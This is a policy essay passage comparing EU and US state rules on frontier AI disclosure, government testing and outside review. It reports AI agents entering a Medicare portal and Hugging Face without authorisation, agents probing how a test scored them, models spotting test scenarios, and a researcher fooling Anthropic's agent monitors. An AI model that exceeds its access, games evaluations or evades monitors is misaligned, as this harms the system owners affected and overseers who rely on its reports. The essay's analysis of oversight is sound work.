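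Companies publish even this summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish one if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model that meets the code's criteria.

Security explains some of these omissions, such as the test samples and the safeguards' limitations. It's harder to see why the public summary can leave out the conditions under which the company's case would fail. Suppose the developer of the hospital model considers it safe only as long as it can't carry out a long attack without human help. If hospital security teams knew this, they could watch for signs that it was no longer true. The company could probably tell them without describing how to carry out an attack.

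OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of a fuller document written for the EU, shows the same problem in company policy. The code requires the full framework to estimate when the company expects to have a model that reaches a higher risk tier, but the public version contains no such estimates. The code also requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory must address. OpenAI's public version sets out tiers only for the other three and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". A reader can't tell whether the AI Office has received something more definite or whether OpenAI hasn't written it yet.

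The public often learns more than the code requires. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards, which accompany new models. California law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Europeans may therefore learn more about outside testing from documents published for California than from those the code requires.

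The AI Office may not see everything either, because companies can redact a Model Report where national security laws that apply to them require it. US law could therefore keep part of an American developer's report from European regulators.

### What three American states receive

The first of the three state laws is California's SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York passed its own bill in 2025 and then replaced most of it. The governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the text. The third law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the technology law tracker Digital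 Policy Alert.

The three laws share most of their wording. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of each model's risks when they release it.

| | EU Act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
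|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Office gets it unredacted; public gets a summary | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions | Published from 2028, with redactions |
| Risk assessment for a release | Full report to AI Office; public gets a summary | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary, in machine-readable form |
| Risks from internal use | No separate regular report | Summary to Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months | Summary to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, usually every three months | Summary to the state's emergency management agency, usually every three months |
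| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who seeks or imposes it | Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

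The states and the public read the same version of a developer's framework. The developer publishes it on its website and can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the complete text for five years. None of the laws expressly requires it to send that text to the state. An attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, which is the most plausible reason for making developers keep it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original bill would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted version. The disclosure and reporting sections of the final act have no such clause.

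California, New York and Illinois receive incident reports and regular risk summaries that the public doesn't. The summaries cover models that developers use internally, including some that may never be released, and are usually due every three months. In California, a developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while officials in New York and Illinois must agree to the change. Journalists can't obtain the reports or summaries through public-records requests because all three states exempt them.

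What each developer discloses also depends on its own standards. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly said the bill didn't prescribe "any particular standards" and only required developers to explain whether and how they dealt with catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its own rules but not for having weak ones.

The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, and a smaller share for larger ones. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model there without filing a statement of their owners and contacts. This resembles a licence but is mostly a registration scheme. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, on top of any unpaid fees.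 The state can set what information the statement contains, which might let officials ask for more than names and addresses.

The laws' definition of catastrophic risk has a more serious gap. Even an incident above the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion counts only if the model did one of a few specified things. For cyberattacks, the model must have acted without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed the hospital model throughout an attack, the incident would probably fall outside this part of the definition, however many patients died. The EU code would treat the same risk as systemic because it covers models that make large cyberattacks easier for people to carry out.

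### Auditors, employees and the public

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it has followed the law's framework and disclosure rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes.

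The auditor's report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy, and if officials ask for access to the report, the law again provides it "with redactions". The auditor, a private firm that the developer chooses and pays, will therefore see material that the state has no clear right to see under the same section. The legislature may have wanted to keep trade secrets out of government files, but it had another way to protect those secrets, because it already exempted unredacted audit reports from public-records requests.

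Employees are better protected in California and Illinois than in New York, where negotiators dropped whistleblower protections and mandatory audits from the final act, according to MultiState. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports with directors every quarter. California's SB 53 contains all three of these requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's channel as an advance on it. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act.

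These employees have the clearest personal remedy in any of the state laws. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that California lets them sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. The New York and Illinois acts expressly give private parties no right to sue over violations, and in California only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. A hospital patient would have to rely on ordinary law, such as a negligence claim, which none of the acts takes away. But the incident report that might help prove the claim would be exempt from a records request, and New York's act confirms that the developer can argue somebody else was responsible.

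The public gets a few things besides published documents. Anyone can report a critical safety incident in the three states, but officials must review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. Each state will also publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, or at least send one to its legislature. California's is due first, from January 2027. Because so few companies develop frontier models, officials may have to leave out much of the detail to keep those companies anonymous.

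SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to consider input from "stakeholders" when proposing changes to the law's definitions. It lists academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, but not patients, consumers or unions. The legislature evidently could have included such groups, because the same law reserves six of 14 seats for labour and public-interest representatives on a temporary group that would plan a public computing cluster, though that part takes effect only if the state funds it. New York's act exempts university research from its duties but gives researchers no role in overseeing companies.

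### Testing before release

Governments can also examine a model directly. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both institutes depended on companies' cooperation from the start. In August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under which it would get access to major new models before and after release and suggest ways to make them safer.

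Some of that access has been extensive. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given AISI versions of its models without the usual refusals, along with non-public details of its safeguards against biological misuse. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which led to fixes. OpenAI said that CAISI had found security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using, and that it had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the work as a success, but the faults were specific and the company had missed them, so skilled reviewers can evidently improve safeguards without any power to punish a company.

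However, these agreements give neither body a veto over a release. When the British government introduced its institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. If testers find a serious problem, they can tell the company and, within the terms of their agreement, perhaps other officials, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

The public may learn of the findings late or not at all. In 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, and published their report four weeks after the release. In most of the American institute's tests of the model's built-in safeguards, known methods for getting round them worked. The institutes' joint report on OpenAI's o1 came out in December, about two weeks after the model's release. Publishing after the release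 gives a company time to fix faults, but customers and other governments can't use the findings when they decide whether to adopt the model. Some other results have appeared only in brief form, in companies' own system cards.

The laws support this testing in small ways. Under the three states' laws, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a company can give it to government testers without first publishing a transparency report. The EU code requires companies to consider risk information from the international network of government testing institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed the network for this purpose. A finding by the British institute could then affect how a company meets its European duties.

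A company might also gain legal protection from an agreement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. Accepting EU requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency would count as doing so. Under that version of the bill, such an agreement could weaken a patient's claim for damages, even though the patient had no part in it.

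### The case for putting governments first

Governments have a good claim to priority over other outsiders because only they can make a company act against its will. A university can ask for access to a model, and a patients' association can complain about one, but neither can order a company to withdraw it. Even a government body that tests models by voluntary agreement probably benefits from the possibility that its government will pass a law if companies stop cooperating.

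Still, this argument is much stronger for some governments than for others. The Commission can demand information and act against a dangerous model. The American states mainly receive what companies send them, though they can bring a case against a company that breaks its promises. These states have priority over other stakeholders more in receiving information than in making decisions.

Some knowledge is also available only to governments. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't fully study whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon outside "a classified context", and says it will work with national security specialists on how to assess the risk. Intelligence agencies may also know which groups are trying to obtain biological weapons or attack hospitals. An academic without clearance can't replace them on these questions. But other parts of the work, such as judging whether a company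 has followed its published framework, don't require secret information.

The last argument is that elected governments answer to voters, while developers answer to their owners and boards, and researchers mostly to other researchers. The attorneys general who can sue under the three state laws are elected, so a Californian who thinks the state has been too lenient with AI companies can vote against its Attorney General. But voters will struggle to judge whether the state was too lenient if the reports the Attorney General acted on are confidential. Most of the people a model affects also live outside the state and can't vote there.

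### The case against

It is unclear whether the officials who receive these reports can understand them. McKay, in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, asked, without claiming to know, whether California's Office of Emergency Services would know what to do with a report of a model behaving deceptively, and whether the Attorney General's staff could evaluate a framework. The emergency office is used to handling fires and earthquakes, and may need specialists to interpret a report about a model deceiving its developer.

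Governments can hire specialists, as AISI has shown, or use outside ones. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, and New York and Illinois charge developers for the cost of administering their laws. Lack of expertise is therefore a weak reason to leave the judgement to the companies, when governments could instead fund the responsible offices properly and involve outside reviewers.

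Political turnover is harder to fix. In October 2023, President Biden used a law on defence production to order developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June, his administration renamed the American institute and also gave it the job of guarding against what the administration considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. The institute may still find security flaws, but foreigners have reason to wonder whether it would support their regulators.

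Statutes last longer than executive orders, though New York amended its act before the act took effect. Giving several bodies the same information would also help, because an auditor or another regulator could still raise a risk if one government lost interest in it. The state laws do little of this. They let officials pass incident reports to other parts of government but give independent researchers no regular access.

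Governments also compete with one another and use AI models themselves. All three state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from what counts as catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. States have limited power over the federal government, so their legislatures may have had little choice. But a government that wants a model for military or intelligence work is both supervisor and customer, and the exclusion covers some of the uses where these roles would conflict most.

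One reply is that governments have their own reasons to prevent catastrophes. A country gains nothing from an attack on its own hospitals, and a new pathogen would put it at risk wherever someone made it. This argument is fairly convincing for biological weapons, but less so for software flaws that an intelligence service could use. The company or independent researchers might warn hospitals about those flaws sooner than the government would.

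Governments should probably take priority where a decision needs compulsion or secret information. That doesn't mean they should be the only outsiders with the full facts, and they have no special claim to decide how much risk people in other countries should accept.

### Who must be told: the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) reached non-public files through a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 10 and 40 days before the Australian government found out on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed.

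It isn't clear that any of the four laws required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's SB 53 was in force, but it counts unauthorised access as a critical safety incident only if the access involves the model's own weights and results in death or injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Reading someone else's files meets neither test. The incident could have qualified if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But OpenAI would then have reported it to California's Office of Emergency Services. State officials could have forwarded the report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't mention foreign governments. New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident.

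The EU code is stricter. If the breach counted as serious, OpenAI would have had five days to report it after learning of its model's involvement. Even if it learned on 31 August, the deadline would have been 5 September. But the report would have gone to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under the EU Act. The code gave Australian officials no right to hear about a breach in Australia, though European officials could arguably have had one, because the code's incident rules don't say that the harm must happen in Europe.

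OpenAI's own framework left external reporting largely to the company's judgement. The company checks whether the law requires a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". Australia's data-breach scheme doesn't necessarily ensure that affected people are told, because it generally requires the organisation that holds their personal information to notify them. If that organisation doesn't know about a breach, it can't assess the breach or warn anyone.

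A company in OpenAI's position has good reasons not to publish immediately. It may not know at first what the agent did, and an early public statement could be wrong or lead attackers to a weakness. But these reasons don't justify keeping the news from the people who run the portal, who can check their own records, close the gap and find out whose information the files contained. A private warning doesn't tell attackers anything, and it doesn't need a finished investigation, since companies can submit incomplete initial reports under the EU code and amend their reports in the American states.

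Under the all-affected principle, anyone whose information was in the files also had a strong claim to know, stronger than that of an official in Sacramento or Brussels. These people would normally depend on the Australian government to tell them, so any delay in telling the government would also have delayed when they found out. The parliamentary hearing let elected representatives ask questions on their behalf, but only after the company had decided when to speak.

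None of the four laws generally requires a developer to promptly warn the owner of a system its model has entered, wherever that owner is. California's 24-hour rule comes closest, because the developer must alert whichever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". The rule applies only to critical safety incidents that put someone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, and only "as required by law". A legislature could adapt it for breaches like this one.

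## How much weight do academics and independent evaluators carry?

Officials, legislators, journalists and patients' groups often depend on a fairly small number of outside specialists to check a developer's safety claims. These specialists include university researchers, nonprofits such as METR, and commercial testing firms. How much they can find out and how freely they can talk about it depend heavily on their arrangement with the developer.

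### Adviser, tester, reviewer and independent researcher

An adviser comments on a company's plans, for example on where to set a capability threshold. A contracted tester examines a model for the company, often before release. A reviewer reads the company's risk report and judges whether the evidence supports its conclusions. An independent researcher studies a released model without asking the company.

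| Position | Access | Pay | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Whatever the company chooses to show | No standard arrangement | The company usually keeps the advice |
| Contracted tester | The model before release, sometimes without its usual refusals | A fee or free use of the model | The company usually checks the text first |
| Reviewer | The risk report with few or no redactions, and answers to questions | Varies; METR accepts free use of models but no fee | Limited by a confidentiality agreement |
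| Independent researcher | The same product as any customer | University salary or grants | No permission needed, but the company may close the account |

Advisers are involved early enough to influence the thresholds everyone else later uses, but outsiders can't easily tell what difference the advisers made. Anthropic sends any outside feedback on a draft Risk Report to the executives who approve it, but doesn't promise to publish it. An academic's warning that a threshold was too high might therefore never become public.

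Testers can point to more results from their work. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it offered its outside assessors some form of compensation, never made payment depend on the results, and reviewed their publications for confidential material and factual accuracy. A fee doesn't make a test worthless, since companies also pay their accountants, but the company's control over who gets the next contract is a greater worry.

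METR has been an adviser, a tester and a reviewer at different times, so a company's statement that it "worked with METR" could mean several things. Donors pay for most of METR's work, but METR's *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). If a company stopped cooperating, METR would lose no fees, but it would lose access that much of its work depends on.

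### Anthropic's review procedure, step by step

Anthropic's policy has an unusually detailed procedure for outside review. Version 3.4 requires a review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version can't judge its conclusions.

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at twice both its expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and further acceleration is likely. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls this "a very high bar".

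If a model could help attackers break into hospitals but couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers, Anthropic could redact most of its report on that model without having to commission a review. Anthropic also doesn't have to commission a review for a model that can replace every researcher, if the public version of the report is complete enough.

The second exemption makes some sense, because anyone can criticise a public report. But members of the public can't ask Anthropic to clarify it, whereas METR asked more than two dozen questions during its early 2026 review.

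The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require a review even if neither condition is met. Since April 2026 it has been able to request one for all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Its newest member is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic notes that he was an academic economist for more than two decades, though he might not qualify as a reviewer himself.

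The trust hadn't used this power when Anthropic published its August Risk Report. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the trust should at least use it next time. The trust can also ask for a private review, which might help the trustees, but the public wouldn't learn anything from it.

Once a full review is under way, it has several stages:

1. Anthropic chooses one or more reviewers, consulting its board and obtaining the trust's approval. Different reviewers may take different sections, provided that somebody outside sees every section.
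2. It sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. It can redact only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and the risk of a leak isn't a sufficient reason.
3. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. This is a deadline for the chosen reviewers, and there is no public consultation.
4. The reviewers assess the information, the reasoning, any disagreements and possible ways to reduce risk. They also judge whether the redactions were reasonable, without revealing the redacted text.

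External reviewers receive the report only after Anthropic's executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes to have the full external review happen before the board and trust review the report, and may later require this. For now, the procedure doesn't require Anthropic to wait for the external reviewers before a release or to respond to them.

Reviewers can't disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, or matters of national security. Otherwise, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. But a reviewer whose main objection concerned a model's architecture might have to state the objection without giving the reason.

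### Which academics would qualify

Reviewers must have significant experience with evaluations for dangerous AI capabilities and tendencies. They should also know how these evaluations can mislead, for example when a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

A computer scientist who designs tests for deceptive behaviour would qualify, and a biologist who has spent several years testing whether models can help people make pathogens probably would too. A political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, an ethicist or an emergency doctor would not, unless they had also worked on AI evaluations. But the doctor may know better than any evaluator what happens to patients when a hospital's computer network goes down.

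Anthropic has a good reason for the requirement, since an inexperienced reviewer could easily take a misleading test at face value. But METR's main criticism in its second review of 2026 concerned a staff survey, and people outside AI have spent decades studying how to write surveys. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. To show that the model couldn't automate research, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

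The survey's most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, so an employee who put the probability at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that their answers would help rule the higher risk level in or out, and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". It then sent direct messages to the five people whose answers implied more risk, asking them to clarify. METR had no reason to think these messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

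A survey methodologist with no experience of AI could have found most of these problems. Anthropic's expertise test would exclude that person as a reviewer, even though the company can divide a report by subject. Requiring only some members of a review team to have experience of AI evaluations would solve this without admitting anyone who would be easily misled about the technical tests.

Academics are often more independent than evaluation firms. Anthropic wants reviewers who are free to be candid, and its example of whom to avoid is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies. A tenured professor meets that standard more easily than a firm whose only customers are AI developers.

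The conflict-of-interest rule may be harder for a university to meet. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the reporting chain must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people can have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. A small nonprofit has only a few people to check, but a professor's reporting chain could run through a dean to the university president, and the university's endowment might own part of Anthropic through a fund. The policy also doesn't specify whether a research grant from Anthropic counts as a financial interest.

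### What the reviews have changed

Between October 2025 and October 2026, METR published reviews of all or part of four Anthropic risk reports. The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a catastrophe. METR saw the redacted passages. Anthropic (2025) edited the report in response, but said the edits clarified the existing situation and did not add safeguards.

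The review of early 2026 shows in more detail what an outsider can change. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and the company returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant and six minor objections that METR then withdrew. One significant objection was that Anthropic's argument focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for success, when they could also arise earlier.

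METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 acting against its developer's intentions was "very low but not negligible". But it thought the model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, which weakened the results. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer advising on whether to release the model wouldn't have had that evidence, and so would have had a weaker basis for agreeing.

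In May, METR went further and judged the evidence in Anthropic's section on automated research inadequate. METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also found that Anthropic had counted one employee's missing answer as a "no", and expected the company to correct this.

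The changes METR describes in these reviews are to the reports and their arguments. These changes are useful because a better argument can show a company where its safeguards are weak, but they give METR much less influence than a say in the release would.

A reviewer can also miss a risk that the company has left out of its report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for about eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on platforms used by outside contractors. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging the conversations for review. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it admitted that its February report had not considered these platforms, and it raised its February risk estimate from very low to low.

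METR hadn't reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even a reviewer who had read them closely would have needed to look around the company's systems to find the gap, because the report didn't mention the platforms.

In August, Anthropic let its own AI model, Mythos 5, review a draft of that month's report by comparing it with the company's internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the model's review criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A company's own product can't provide independent review, but this one's findings suggest what a human outsider might find with access to more than a report and a shared message channel.

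METR's editorial independence was also limited in early 2026. Its confidentiality agreement let Anthropic check the reviews for sensitive information, and the company had a general right to veto their publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but METR softened one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. The two organisations described the arrangement as a pilot, and METR wants future checks to cover redactions only. Version 3.4 promises reviewers more freedom than METR had then.

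### Researchers who work without permission

An independent researcher can publish without Anthropic's approval, but may be unable to do the research if the company objects. Testing a safeguard often means trying to break it, which companies' terms of service generally forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that the threat of account suspensions or lawsuits discouraged public-interest research. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting their proposals.

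"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asks AI companies to make two commitments. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts, either by letting bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance or by giving researchers a fair appeal after a suspension. Outside vetting matters because a company that runs its own access programme can favour researchers it expects to be friendly.

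*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected company. Suppose the security researcher from the hospital example finds wording that gets past one model's filters. The same wording may work on several rivals' models, but she may not know whom to tell at each company, or whether telling them would get her into trouble.

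Progress since then has been uneven. In October 2024, US officials refused to exempt this kind of AI research from the law against circumventing digital locks, partly because the main obstacles seemed to be companies' terms of service and account bans. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, published template safe-harbour wording for AI research, but it protects researchers only where a company adopts it.

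The EU code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The companies must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay a publication by more than 30 business days. The code contains exceptions, for example for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

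This would help a university laboratory that wants to study a model closely but has no personal contacts at the company. However, each company sets the criteria for accepting applicants, and an academic it rejects can use only the ordinary product under its usual terms of service.

### Who pays the auditor

Unlike someone reviewing a single report, an auditor checks a company's practices against a standard and can look for evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams and colleagues, considers audits of whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic's yearly procedural review is an audit of this kind, and Illinois will require one from 2028.

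In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues argue for deeper audits and propose four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level is limited in time and relies on some non-public information, while one at the highest level would give confidence even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The upper levels need verification methods that aren't ready yet.

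More access won't help much if auditors are afraid to report what they find. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

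The researchers then changed the system for some factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. An AI audit also requires more judgement than reading a pollution meter, so it is harder to recheck. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that a reviewer chosen by a company can still be blunt, but METR, unlike a commercial auditor, doesn't depend on fees. It would be sensible to stop auditors' pay from depending on the company's satisfaction before many firms enter the business.

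Companies report outside testing inconsistently, so it's hard to say how common it is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng and colleagues, covered 30 AI agents and found no public information about third-party testing for 23 of them. Only four had a system card of their own. The first figure may understate how much testing is done, because many agents run on another company's model, which outsiders may have tested separately.

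METR has tried comparing companies directly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful to readers who can't see the evidence. But the companies took part voluntarily, so a developer with worse safeguards could have stayed out.

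### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, published reports on the attack. OpenAI released its own technical report the same day.

METR called its work a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. To reach that conclusion, the outside investigators needed OpenAI's records of what the agents had written, because the damage at Hugging Face alone would not have been enough evidence.

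The investigation's analysis was therefore independent, but it relied on OpenAI for much of its evidence. METR lists it as a "partnership", the same label it gives to its reviews of Anthropic's reports. The company frameworks gave outside investigators no right to the records and gave Hugging Face no right to appoint an investigator. OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating, but another developer could have refused, or admitted only a consultant who would report privately.

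Even members of the US Congress have had to ask a company whether it would publish an outside reviewer's findings. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an in-depth analysis of these incidents and one other. The company also said it would work with METR on an independent review. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether Anthropic would publish METR's findings in full, by what date, and whether it would hold back comparable training runs until METR had finished. They also complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to provide information they had already requested.

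### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers embed outside evaluators in their organisations, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort" (METR, 2026). METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and that current models would therefore find this very hard.

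Anthropic learned something from this that METR couldn't have learned from a risk report. An evaluator working inside a company can try out a safeguard, ask the engineers why they built it that way, and get involved before executives approve a report. They could also notice something like the contractor platforms, because they wouldn't be limited to the risks the company had thought to write about.

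Short placements have continued since the pledges. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. That work is valuable, but it falls short of having an evaluator permanently inside the company with access to whatever they need.

The pledges also remain voluntary. Anthropic's version 3.4 and OpenAI's framework of May 2026 both predate them and contain no rules on embedded evaluators. To give its pledge some force, a company would have to state what the evaluators can see, whom they can warn, whether it can remove them, and whether they can publish without its consent. An evaluator who can see everything but can warn only the chief executive would have little more power than an employee, and California's whistleblower protections for employees might not cover someone who works for another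 organisation.

Evaluators who spend a long time inside a company may come to share its view of what is normal. This is a common worry in banking, where supervisors have stationed examiners inside large banks for years. Rotating the evaluators would help, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

### Scientific panels

Academics have a more prominent role on scientific panels. These panels usually sum up what researchers know about AI in general, while an evaluator examines a particular model or company.

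The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which draws on more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate members of its advisory panel. The writers summarise evidence about AI's capabilities and risks but don't recommend particular policies, and the panel can't order a company or government to do anything. Groups with no authors on the report can still comment on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) thanks civil society reviewers including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Mozilla Foundation.

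The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 scientists and other experts. The Secretary-General proposed the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report that should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Appointment by the General Assembly gives the panel a broader political mandate than any evaluator has. But it has no power to inspect models, and the United States, where most leading developers are based, voted against its appointment.

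The EU's scientific panel is the only one of the three that can start a regulatory process. The European Commission selects its members, up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission can then evaluate the model and use its powers under the AI Act. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but the Commission decides whether to do it.

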